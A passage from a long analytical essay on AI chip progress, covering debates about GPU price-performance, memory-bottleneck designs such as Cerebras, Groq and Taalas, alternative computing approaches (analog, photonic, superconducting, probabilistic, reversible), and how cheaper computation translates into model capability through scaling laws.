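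He accepts that companies can still gain by arranging racks of chips better, for example by moving key-value caches between machines more efficiently. But he expects these gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. Developers need exponentially more computation to keep improving their models steadily, and without better GPUs their costs would rise just as steeply. In December 2025, he estimated that scaling could continue for one or perhaps two more years.

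The data contradict his claim about price-performance. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, already had matrix units, HBM and 16-bit arithmetic. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB200, an early Blackwell chip, offers 2.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, and the GB300 offers 3.6 times as much. Part of the GB300's advantage over the GB200 comes from running 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, where the GB200 runs it twice as fast.

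The GB200 figure is the better test because it excludes most of Dettmers's one-off features. A 2.7-fold gain over four and a half years is about 25 percent a year. So even without those features, GPUs have kept improving since 2018, but at perhaps half the recent rate of 49 percent a year.

Dettmers looks closer to right about 4-bit numbers. The newest chips and models have moved to 4 bits, and no major manufacturer seems to have made 2-bit arithmetic the next step. Amazon may have found a way to go a little lower. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, a new coding method in Amazon's Trainium4 chip shrank the key-value cache by a factor of 3.5 in internal tests without making the model worse. That works out to about 4.6 bits per number if the original cache used 16-bit numbers, which is no improvement on existing formats, or about 2.3 if it used 8-bit numbers, which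 would be well below the point where Dettmers expected losses.

It is too early to judge his forecast for racks. By Epoch's index, Rubin will be about 2.2 times as good as the GB300 at running agents, much less than the eightfold gain before it. The gains are slowing, as he predicted, but a doubling in one generation suggests they have not ended. AI capabilities had not leveled off by November 2026 either, when Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* showed its capabilities index still rising by 14 points a year, as it had since September 2024.

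Dan Fu replied to Dettmers that developers waste most of the speed they already have. According to Together AI's summary, he estimates that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 percent of peak speed, and that inference often uses less than 10 percent. Fu also argued that the models of the time gave little evidence of what the latest chips could do, because developers had trained them on older ones.

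The 20 percent figure depends on what counts as peak speed. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million chip-hours. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight, so each chip performed roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is 17 percent of the chip's peak at 8 bits and 35 percent of its peak at 16 bits. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, so 17 percent is a fair figure. But part of the apparent waste arose because Nvidia doubled the peak by adding 8-bit arithmetic, and the rest of the system did not speed up to match. Meta, which trained Llama 3.1 at 16 bits, reported using 38 to 43 percent of the 16-bit peak.

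Fu's figure for inference still holds on the newest hardware. AMD says its MI455X produces 21,333 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1, up to 30 percent more than Nvidia's published result for Rubin. That implies about 16,400 tokens a second for Rubin, though PCQuest cautions that AMD compared its own laboratory test with an earlier Nvidia submission. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, and inference takes two operations per weight, so Rubin performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That is between 3 and 4 percent of its 4-bit peak, or slightly more if we count reading the prompts.

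This also supports Dettmers, because the arithmetic units are idle mainly while they wait for data. Better software can reduce the waiting, for example by grouping users' requests better, but it can't make the memory faster. Most of the headroom Fu sees in inference may therefore be out of reach without the kind of hardware improvement that Dettmers thinks is ending.

Developers can still get more computation out of their chips in training, but only up to a limit. A developer who uses 20 percent of peak speed could gain fivefold at most, and 2 to 2.5-fold by reaching the 40 to 50 percent that well-run training achieves at 16 bits. Suppose that over five years developers raise the share they use by half and also get Nvidia's 1.9-fold gain from 4-bit training. If hardware improves by 25 percent a year over the same period, useful computation per dollar would grow by about 54 percent a year,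 slightly faster than price-performance has grown recently. After five years, growth would fall back to 25 percent unless someone found another source of gains.

### Digital chips that move less data

Dettmers and Fu both discussed a future with more varied hardware in their January 2026 debate for FirstMark. Several companies are trying to get around the memory bottleneck while keeping ordinary digital transistors. Their designs mostly speed up inference, but faster inference can also help training, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt many tasks.

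The table compares three of these designs with a GPU. The last column shows how many chips it takes to hold 70 billion 8-bit weights, excluding key-value caches.

| Chip | Memory for weights | Speed of that memory | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB, beside the processor | 8 TB/s | 1 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB, across a whole wafer | 21,000 TB/s | 2 |
| Groq's first chip | 0.23 GB, on the processor | 80 TB/s | About 300 |
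| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion fixed weights | No fetching | About 9, made to order |

#### Wafer-scale chips

Manufacturers normally cut a wafer into dozens of chips, which communicate through packages and cables. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, and TSMC adds wiring across the gaps where it would otherwise cut. The wafer holds hundreds of thousands of small cores, each with its own memory beside it. Every wafer has some defects, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes the wiring around the faulty ones.

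Cerebras hardware produces a single reply faster than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In May 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens a second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras, compared with just over 1,000 on Blackwell. A GPU operator can serve many users at once, so the result doesn't show which system produces more tokens per dollar.

The main weakness of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips is their limited memory capacity. On-chip memory (SRAM) needs about six transistors per bit, and Hennessy's slides show it shrinking more slowly than other circuits. Between Cerebras's second and third generations, the transistor count rose from 2.6 trillion to 4 trillion, but memory rose only from 40 gigabytes to 44. Storing a trillion 8-bit weights would take at least 23 wafers. Cerebras systems also draw more power than GPUs when idle, so they are efficient only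 if the owner keeps them busy.

#### Keeping the model in on-chip memory

Groq also relies on SRAM, but it uses many chips of normal size. Software schedules every data movement in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the chips don't need the complicated circuits that normally select what to fetch next. Each chip holds part of the model and passes its results to the next chip.

In February 2024, Artificial Analysis measured Groq's service running a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 241 tokens a second, more than twice the speed of any other provider it tested. But each Groq chip has little memory, and Caballo Compute's *InferBench* estimates that a model of this size needs hundreds of them. A customer has to buy and power them all even to serve a few users. Nvidia still agreed in December 2025 to pay a reported $20 billion to license Groq's technology, so it evidently expects SRAM designs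 like Groq's to be useful alongside its GPUs.

Amazon uses SRAM for only part of the work. Its Trainium3SR system processes the prompt on an ordinary Trainium3 chip, because handling many tokens at once makes good use of the arithmetic units. A new SRAM chip then generates the reply. According to Computertrends, Amazon claims this raises the speed of its Ergo coding model from just over 400 tokens a second to as much as 2,200. Amazon began a limited preview in December 2026, so outsiders have had little chance to test the system. Splitting the work reduces the waste on each chip, but an operator has to guess the right mix of the two, and a change in how people use the model could leave one kind idle.

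#### Memory stacked on logic

HBM sits beside the processor, so all its data has to cross the processor's edge. Memory stacked directly on top could connect across the whole surface, through many more and much shorter wires. Unlike SRAM designs, it could in principle combine short distances with large capacity. Chen and colleagues make this dense stacking central to their plan for a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency.

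Heat is the main obstacle to stacking memory with a processor. A large AI processor gives off around a kilowatt or more, and the memory would sit in the path of that heat. Ordinary memory chips store each bit as a small charge that leaks away faster when they are hot, so they have to spend more time and energy refreshing it. Hennessy also lists connection density and yield as obstacles. If each layer has a 90 percent chance of working and the manufacturer can't test the layers before joining them, only 59 percent of five-layer stacks will work.

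Hennessy considers it impractical to build several layers of transistors within one chip, because making the upper layers can damage those below. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have made some progress on this. In December 2025 they reported a prototype that was about four times as fast as a comparable flat chip. A commercial American factory made it at temperatures low enough to avoid damaging the lower layers. The prototype was far smaller than an AI accelerator, and the researchers measured its speed themselves. The result supports the idea that shorter distances help, but it provides little evidence about heat in a kilowatt chip.

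#### Chips hard-wired for one model

Taalas goes furthest by removing the need to fetch weights. It builds each weight into the chip's wiring, next to the circuit that uses it. Only a few layers of wiring change from one model to the next. A small amount of ordinary memory holds the key-value cache and minor adjustments to the model.

Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens a second for one user of a small Llama model from 2024 with 8 billion weights. The company says it had to store some weights in as few as 3 bits, which made the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. A model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips of the same capacity, each wired differently. The chips also can't train a new model, because their weights can't change.

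Taalas says it can turn a new model into a working chip in two months. If a customer replaces its model every six months, each set of chips is in use for only four months before the next model arrives. After that, the chips are worth running only if some users are happy with the old model. The design is much better suited to a company that keeps the same model for years, for instance to transcribe speech or sort email, than to a frontier developer.

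## Chips that compute by other physical means

Cerebras, Groq and Taalas compute with ordinary digital transistors, so the CMOS energy limit applies to them. Five other approaches compute with analog currents, light, superconductors, random noise or circuits that recover their own energy. Some could greatly reduce the energy used in one step of the calculation, but none seems to have run a large AI model with less energy than a GPU in a published test.

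### What a cheaper multiplication saves

Developers of these chips usually report the energy of a single operation, but their customers pay for a whole system. Suppose matrix arithmetic takes 40 percent of a system's energy and a new device cuts that energy by a factor of 100. For every 100 joules the system used before, arithmetic now takes 0.4 joules instead of 40. The other 60, for memory, links between chips and everything else, stay the same. The total falls to 60.4 joules, which makes the system 1.66 times as efficient, and it could not fall below 60 even if arithmetic used no energy.

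The result depends mostly on arithmetic's original share of the energy.

| Share of energy used by arithmetic | Energy left after a 100-fold saving | Gain for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 50x |
| 80% | 20.8% | 4.8x |
| 40% | 60.4% | 1.66x |
| 10% | 90.1% | 1.11x |
| 1% | 99.0% | 1.01x |

When a language model writes replies, arithmetic's share of the energy can be very low. The survey *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) estimates that moving the model's data during this work takes about 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic, which corresponds to the last row of the table.

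A device can save much more energy if it also reduces data movement. Suppose that fetching weights uses 30 of the 60 remaining joules, and that the new device avoids this by keeping the weights where it computes. The total then falls to 30.4 joules. If converting signals from one form to another takes 10 joules, the total rises to 40.4, and the system is about 2.5 times as efficient as the original. These figures are invented, but they show why the energy use that a device adds and removes matters more than how fast it multiplies.

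Electricity also adds only about a tenth to the price of an H100 over five years, so cutting power by 40 percent would lower the combined cost of the chip and its electricity by less than 4 percent. The power saving matters more to an operator who can't get more electricity, because the same supply could then run 1.66 times as much computation.

### Analog in-memory computing

An analog chip represents a number by the size of a physical quantity instead of a string of bits. In analog in-memory computing, each input is a voltage and each weight is the conductance of a memory cell (how easily current flows through it). The current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, so each cell multiplies its input by its weight. Cells in the same column share a wire, and their currents add up.

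For example, inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts across cells of 2 and 3 microsiemens produce currents of 0.2 and 0.6 microamps. The wire the cells share carries 0.8 microamps, which is the weighted sum of the inputs. A grid of cells does this for every column at once, so it multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the weights.

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert the inputs into voltages or pulses and the currents back into bits. It also has to tolerate noise. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron. The test chip is a logic chip bonded to flash memory of the kind used in phones, which stacks cells in many layers. Each cell is set to one of 16 conductances. Inputs enter one bit at a time, and a circuit on each column counts how often the current fills a small capacitor.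 That count is the digital result. A full multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds.

Cells don't hold their conductance exactly, wires have resistance, and some charge is left uncounted in the capacitor. The resulting errors are about as large as those of a digital chip with 3- or 4-bit weights. The team tested an image classifier with 11 million weights, all stored on the chip. An ordinary computer carried out the operations that did not involve weights. The classifier scored 95.96 percent on a test with ten categories, compared with 96.39 percent in software, and 76.57 percent on a test with 100 categories, compared with 79.8 percent in software.

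The chip's main advance is its density of about 5 million weights per square millimetre, 12 times that of the densest earlier analog chip in the team's comparison. A trillion weights would fit on about three wafers of memory, compared with 23 Cerebras wafers at 8 bits per weight. However, only one layer of each grid can compute at a time.

Its energy efficiency is less impressive. The chip performs up to 4.2 trillion operations per joule, while a Rubin site can reach 14 trillion at 4 bits. But a Rubin site drawing full power does only about 0.5 trillion useful operations per joule when a model writes replies at the DeepSeek-R1 speed that AMD's comparison implies. An analog chip that stayed busy could therefore be up to nine times as efficient. The real advantage would be smaller, because the analog figure covers only the computing grids. It leaves out the links between chips and also the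 key-value cache, which changes with every token and so would have to stay in ordinary memory.

Digital circuits can also compute inside memory. Narayanan and colleagues list a digital design from 2026 that performs 63 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit weights, 15 times as many as their own chip. The digital design uses SRAM, which holds far fewer weights, and its figure excludes the energy for reloading them. Still, most of the energy savings may not come from analog arithmetic. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* reports that recent analog multipliers use over 37 percent less power than similar digital circuits, which is far short of a 100-fold reduction.

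*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes to save more by permanently fixing most of a model's weights in analog hardware. The weights could be packed more densely without the circuits for reprogramming them. As with Taalas's digital chips, a new model would need new hardware.

### Photonic computing

A photonic chip represents a number by the brightness of a light beam. To multiply that number by a fraction, it sends the beam through a device that lets that fraction of the light pass. A beam of brightness 0.8 sent through a device set to 0.5 comes out at 0.4. A light detector then adds up several beams by turning them into one current.

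Light can cross a chip without charging a wire, which removes one of the limits on CMOS chips. Several wavelengths can share the same path, and each multiplication is very fast. But the chip also needs lasers, devices that put electrical signals onto the light, and amplifiers and converters that read the result. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), a study of a photonic image model, found that converting analog signals back to digital used more energy than any other part of the system, although light did most of the computing.

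Larger matrices need fewer conversions per multiplication, because doubling both the inputs and the outputs doubles the conversions but quadruples the multiplications. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) modelled how large three common designs could grow, assuming 8-bit inputs and the equivalent of 4-bit weights.

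| Design | What limits its size | Largest matrix | Most operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microrings, each tuned to one wavelength | Number of separate wavelengths | 100 × 100 | 15 trillion |
| Crossbar of light absorbers | Light lost in splitting and merging beams | 100 × 100 | 0.4 trillion |
| Mesh of adjustable beam splitters | Light lost in each splitter | 800 × 800 | 10 trillion |

In a 100 × 100 crossbar, only a ten-thousandth of the light from an input reaches a given output. In a mesh of the same size, light passes through about 100 splitters. If each loses 5 percent of the light, only half a percent survives before the chip divides it among the outputs. Stronger lasers can make up for the loss, but they use more energy.

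Optical devices are also much larger than transistors. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume about 900 square micrometres for a typical optical weight. At that size, a trillion weights would cover 900 square metres, compared with about a fifth of a square metre at the density of the IBM and Micron chip. A photonic processor therefore has to keep loading weights from electronic memory, which involves much of the data movement that analog in-memory chips avoid.

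The most advanced published photonic processor for AI comes from the American company Lightmatter. It uses light to distribute the inputs and electronics to weight and add them. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second from 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, about 60 percent of what an H100 achieves at 16 bits. According to Physics World, each 128 × 128 core, including its control circuits, measures 14 by 25 millimetres, or only 47 weights per square millimetre.

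The processor ran existing image, language and game-playing networks without retraining them. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, put its accuracy on one image test at 97.8 percent of the digital result. They work for Lightelligence, a rival company whose 64 × 64 chip completes a matrix multiplication in 3 nanoseconds. Lightelligence reports that its chip solved certain optimisation problems about 100 times faster than GPUs, but that result doesn't show that the chip can run a language model cheaply.

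*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted academic prototype with nine inputs and three outputs. Its multiplications had an average error of 19 percent, which fell to 11 percent when the team repeated each one four times and averaged the results. Halving random noise takes about four times as many repeats, so each extra bit of precision makes the computation about four times as long. The system classified handwritten digits with 98 percent accuracy, but reached only 72 percent on a harder test with 400 small photographs.

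The prototype performs 0.022 trillion operations per joule, based on projected power use, compared with about 2.8 trillion for Nvidia's H200 without sparsity. Most of the energy goes to converters and amplifiers. A 100 × 100 version would do 370 times as many multiplications with 17 times as many inputs and outputs. If energy use rose only in proportion to the inputs and outputs, efficiency would reach about 0.5 trillion operations per joule, still less than a fifth of the H200's. Running the chip faster would not easily close the gap either. In *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026), accuracy at classifying flowers fell from 93.3 to 83.3 percent when the researchers doubled the data rate.

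A small photonic chip can run a larger network by splitting the matrix multiplication into pieces. The 16 × 16 chip in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) did this for the main matrix operations of a transformer that sorts news articles. But a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs would take about 390,000 pieces, each with its own weights to load. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites modelling in which light saves energy mainly when models and batches are large. Photonics would therefore help least when a model serves a single user, a case that conventional chips also handle less well than large batches.

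The German company Q.ANT is closest to selling photonic computing for AI. In November 2026 it demonstrated a language model running partly on an AMD GPU and partly on its own processor, which used light to calculate a Fourier transform. The transform replaced part of the model's attention mechanism, the step that relates each token to the others. The announcement included no comparison of speed or energy use, according to *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026), a Russian news report.

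Q.ANT's energy claims need similar care. Alliancy's *L’IA se heurte au mur énergétique, le calcul photonique veut le repousser* reports the company's claim that it cut energy use 30-fold in image classification. But when the company modelled its processors alongside CPUs and GPUs, the saving was only four- to fivefold. Its chief executive said that nobody had yet shown even this smaller saving on real hardware, according to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026). The processors are now in a pilot at the cloud company IONOS, where more than 30 engineering teams are developing models for them. These teams, and ARIA's planned rack with Lumai, could provide the independent measurements that photonic computing lacks.

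Light is already useful for carrying data between chips. Lightmatter says it is now fully committed to this problem. Optical links reduce part of the 60 joules in the example that a better multiplier doesn't affect, though they don't reduce the energy used for multiplication.

### Superconducting logic

In most superconducting logic, a bit is the presence or absence of a tiny voltage pulse. A Josephson junction, the switch in IBM's cancelled computer, releases a pulse when the current through it passes a threshold. The circuits multiply with logic gates, as ordinary digital chips do, but the pulses travel along wires that have no resistance. This nearly eliminates the energy used by wires, which makes up about half of the CMOS limit.

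Each switch in superconducting logic uses an energy roughly equal to the threshold current times the magnetic flux quantum, 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers. At a typical current of 100 microamps, this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 500 times less than the most efficient CMOS gates use. But the chip has to stay at about 4 kelvin, and a real refrigerator uses several hundred joules or more to remove one joule at that temperature, well above the theoretical minimum of 74. If it uses 500 joules, each switch takes 10⁻¹⁶ joules in total, the same as the best CMOS gate. That would still be a tenth of the energy used by a CMOS gate that takes 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

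Low density makes this advantage hard to use. In 2021, researchers at Yokohama National University described a 4-bit superconducting processor with about 20,000 junctions, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Superconducting memory is also bulky, for the reasons that held up IBM. If the weights stay in ordinary memory outside the refrigerator, the system still has to spend energy moving them into the cold. No superconducting processor appears to have run a neural network of useful size.

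### Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips

Engineers normally use extra energy to keep noise from changing a chip's results. Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips use the noise to produce random samples. Their simplest building block is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which keeps flipping between 0 and 1. *Polymer-based probabilistic bits for thermodynamic computing* (2025) describes one made from a plastic whose resistance fluctuates. This makes a voltage fluctuate too, and a circuit outputs 1 when that voltage is above a threshold and 0 when it is below. Changing the input voltage changes how often each value appears.

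To make useful samples, a designer connects many p-bits and gives every combination of values an energy. Each p-bit then updates according to the current values of its neighbours. After many updates, the network visits each combination x with probability:

p(x) ∝ e^(−βE(x))

E is the energy, and β sets how much more often low-energy combinations appear than high-energy ones. If β is 1, a combination appears 2.7 times as often as another whose energy is one unit higher. The designer chooses the energies so that good answers to a problem have low energy. Some chips use continuous voltages instead of bits, but the principle is the same.

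A chip that gets its randomness from physical noise doesn't have to calculate random numbers or send them around the chip. *A Unified Performance-Cost Landscape of Parallel p-bit Ising Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which small magnetic devices produced randomness within nanoseconds. But a network of these devices needs many updates before its samples are reliable, and each update still requires a weighted sum of the neighbours' values.

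Most of the larger prototypes don't use physical noise yet. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that uses calculated random numbers and runs on an FPGA, a digital chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. In one test, the machine had to find two numbers whose product is 4,891. Each pair of guesses, a and b, was assigned an energy of (ab − 4,891)², which is zero when the answer is correct. The machine holds b fixed and draws a new value of a that tends to lower the energy, then does the same for b. It found 67 and 73 in about 96 microseconds on average.

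This was about 33,000 times as fast as a standard method for binary variables running on a processor, but most of the gain came from describing the problem with continuous variables rather than from the probabilistic hardware. That change made the program 3,000 times as fast on the same processor, and moving it to the FPGA added a factor of 11. With a different search schedule, the FPGA was only 1.22 times as fast as the processor. A specialised program that constructed candidates directly was faster than the new method on the processor.

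*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a much larger machine, also built from FPGAs. With about 50,000 p-bits active, it made 2.5 trillion updates a second using 150 to 180 watts, or about 65 picojoules per update. A custom chip with physical noise should do better, but that needs to be measured. In 2025, the company Normal Computing reported that a circuit board with eight connected cells, which does use physical noise, had drawn random samples and inverted small matrices.

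Current language models would gain almost nothing from chips that generate random samples efficiently. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations for each token and then uses a single random number to choose the token. Probabilistic chips would help only if developers built models in which sampling replaced much of the matrix arithmetic.

*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) tries this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. It shifts more of the work to repeated sampling, which suits p-bits. Its efficiency comparison covers only the production of raw random numbers, and its figures for magnetic devices are projections. Extropic has estimated that its chips could match GPUs on a simple image task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. That estimate also comes from modelling, and the task is far easier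 than the tasks people use large models for.

### Reversible computing

Reversible chips can use ordinary CMOS transistors and represent bits as voltages in the usual way. They differ in how they switch. An ordinary gate connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and later drains it to ground, and the energy turns into heat. A reversible gate raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so most of the energy flows back to the supply. With a wire of capacitance C, a path of resistance R and a voltage change that takes time t, the loss is roughly:

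energy lost = C × V² × (RC / t)

An abrupt switch loses half of C × V². If the change takes 100 times as long as RC, the gate loses a hundredth of C × V², which is 50 times less. In principle, slower switching can make this loss arbitrarily small, but leakage limits the savings because current keeps escaping for as long as the operation lasts.

The circuit must also avoid erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be worked out from a 0. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards. After using an intermediate result, the circuit undoes the steps that produced the result and recovers the energy, instead of deleting it. Because the circuit erases nothing, the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for these operations. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues note in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* that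 fully reversible programs generally need extra steps or memory.

They also point out that some irreversible operations can have a very low minimum energy use. Writing a bit erases little information if the new value nearly always matches the old one. In their example, a memory cell whose value rarely changes has a minimum less than a thousandth of an AND gate's. This might suit a chip that keeps learning slowly, but present devices use so much more energy than the minimum that the difference doesn't matter yet.

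The most optimistic figures for reversible CMOS come from models. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) used the industry's roadmap to compare reversible CMOS with conventional logic at the same power. In their model, reversible circuits did up to about 400 times as much computation, but only in chips that used a hundredth of a watt each, compared with an H100's 700 watts. The advantage shrinks as chips are allowed more power per unit of area, because the circuits then have to switch faster.

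Reversible chips, like low-voltage chips, run slowly, so the same work takes more of them. Suppose a reversible version of the H100 runs a tenth as fast and uses a tenth as much energy per operation. Replacing one H100 would take ten of them. At $30,000 each, they would cost $270,000 more and save $2,700 of electricity over five years. Reversible computing would make economic sense only if chips became far cheaper or if designers could stack many layers of transistors. Slow layers give off little heat, so a tall stack of them might do more work than a few fast ones.

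The circuits also need a power supply that can reuse the energy they return. Frank and Edwards describe a resonator, an electrical counterpart of a pendulum, that lost about 0.2 percent of its energy per cycle in simulations. A chip's circuits would probably lose more. Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank worked, sent a small test chip for manufacture in 2020. Frank has since joined Vaire Computing, which wants to commercialise the technology. The company said in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in a small circuit. *Industry perspective* (Frank and Edwards, 2025) presents the company's view that future digital computing will inevitably be based on reversible CMOS.

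Their case relies partly on how close conventional CMOS is to its limit. In 2023, they estimated that the energy a gate uses could fall by a factor of about two on the industry's roadmap, and by a factor of eight before thermal noise becomes a serious problem. Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate is for a complete arithmetic operation, so it also includes savings from using fewer switches and shorter, better wires. Both estimates could be right, but then most of the 200-fold gain would have to come from better circuit design and wiring rather than better transistors.

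### Which approaches lead past the CMOS limit

Present chips are so far below the CMOS limit that an approach can be valuable without passing it. Analog and photonic chips would pass it only with very large matrices. Suppose each conversion between analog and digital takes 1 picojoule, an assumed round figure, and the rest of the multiplication takes no energy. Multiplying by an N × N matrix takes 2N conversions for 2N² operations, so each operation takes 1/N picojoules. N would have to be about 4,700 to pass Ho and colleagues' limit for 4-bit numbers. At N = 800, the largest photonic matrix in the modelling study, the chip would be about 60 times as efficient as a Rubin site at 4 bits but would fall short of the limit by a factor of six.

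| Approach | Relation to the CMOS limit | Most advanced stage | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | Better efficiency below the limit | Test chip | None in the 2026 test |
| Photonic | Better efficiency below the limit, unless matrices grow much larger | Test chips and a pilot product | Small models, and part of one in a demonstration |
| Superconducting | Possible way past it, after cooling | Small test chips | None known |
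| Thermodynamic or probabilistic | Replaces some arithmetic, without changing the limit for the rest | FPGA prototypes and small circuits | None known |
| Reversible | Possible way past both the CMOS and Landauer limits | Simulations and small test chips | None known |

The approaches that could raise the physical ceiling most are therefore among the least developed. Reversible CMOS has one practical advantage over superconducting logic, because existing factories can make its transistors. Its developers may avoid much of the long wait usual for new devices, but they still have to design efficient resonators and entire reversible processors, and find a use that justifies the price of slow chips.

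## How cheaper computation turns into AI capability

The central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient, but AI capability would grow by less than that because models gain less and less from each extra operation. Capability is usually measured by error in predicting text, and ten times as much computation cuts the part of that error that training can remove by only 19 to 30 percent. Yet a small drop in error can let a model complete much longer tasks, so the same improvement in chips can look modest or large depending on the measure.

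### What ten times as much computation buys

Researchers calculate a language model's loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to each correct next token, then averaging over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 5.5 percent would have a loss of 2.9. Loss follows the curve introduced earlier, L = E + K × C^(−κ), which researchers call a scaling law. The exponent κ determines how quickly extra training compute C brings the loss down towards the floor E. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9 and measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers. A similar study had found 0.092 to 0.106, while the Chinchilla study of 2022, which used different text and split it into tokens differently, found 0.154.

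With an exponent of 0.093, ten times as much computation multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81. A model with a loss of 2.9 is 1.0 above the floor of 1.9, so its loss would fall to 2.71. The typical probability it assigns to the correct token would rise from 5.5 to 6.7 percent.

| Increase in training compute | Loss above the floor removed, κ = 0.093 | κ = 0.154 |
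|---|---|---|
| 10x | 19% | 30% |
| 200x | 39% | 56% |
| 1,000x | 47% | 65% |
| 1,000,000x | 72% | 88% |

The 200-fold row corresponds to the central estimate for CMOS, and the last row corresponds roughly to Forethought's estimate for chips near the Landauer limit. The exponent matters a great deal for increases this large. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much computation with an exponent of 0.154 and about 1,700 times as much with an exponent of 0.093.

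Lu argues that C should stand for "logical compute", the operations that the training method calls for, regardless of how the hardware carries them out. Each further step down the curve takes a multiple of the computation used so far, so a developer with a fixed budget needs efficiency to keep doubling.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this kind of relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but it is an observed pattern that could break down at larger scales.

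### From loss to useful work

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do because it averages over every token, and most tokens matter little. One wrong digit barely changes the loss on a page of text but can ruin a calculation.

Small gains in accuracy per step can also let a model complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, independent of the other steps. It has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. If it makes half as many mistakes, it has about the same chance of completing a task twice as long.

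A lower loss may also fail to produce anything customers want. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as the scaling laws implied but which OpenAI later discontinued.

Two other measures are closer to practical ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so models given different tests can be compared. The index is rising by 14 points a year, a pace Epoch AI dates to the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the faster rise probably comes more from the new method, and the extra computation it uses when answering, than from larger training runs.

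The second measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks are mostly in software and research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at four to seven months.

At those rates, the horizon doubles between 1.7 and 3 times while the index rises by 14 points, so each doubling corresponds to roughly 5 to 8 points. The same progress therefore appears linear on the index and exponential when measured by the horizon. Whether returns to computation are diminishing depends on how much a longer task or a higher score is worth, which neither scale measures.

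### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Developers have increased training compute mainly by spending more. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold for the fivefold yearly growth. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Because these factors multiply, each one's share is a ratio of logarithms:

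hardware's share = log 1.49 ÷ log 5 = 0.25

Better chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending accounts for about three quarters. If chips improved at the slower rate of 1.4-fold a year, their share would be about a fifth.

Some of the extra money pays for longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the largest runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The limit exists because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If these improve together at a continuous rate r, a run that lasts T years and ends on a fixed date yields effective compute in proportion to:

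T × e^(−rT)

This is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best run length is 8.6 months. Faster hardware progress would shorten the best run slightly, to eight months at 1.49-fold a year.

It will also be hard to keep raising spending on chips at this rate. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) compares the actual growth in training compute with the rate that would maximise a developer's profit. Actual growth is faster under most of the paper's assumptions about demand. It matches the profit-maximising rate only if each improvement in model quality is worth slightly less to customers than the last.

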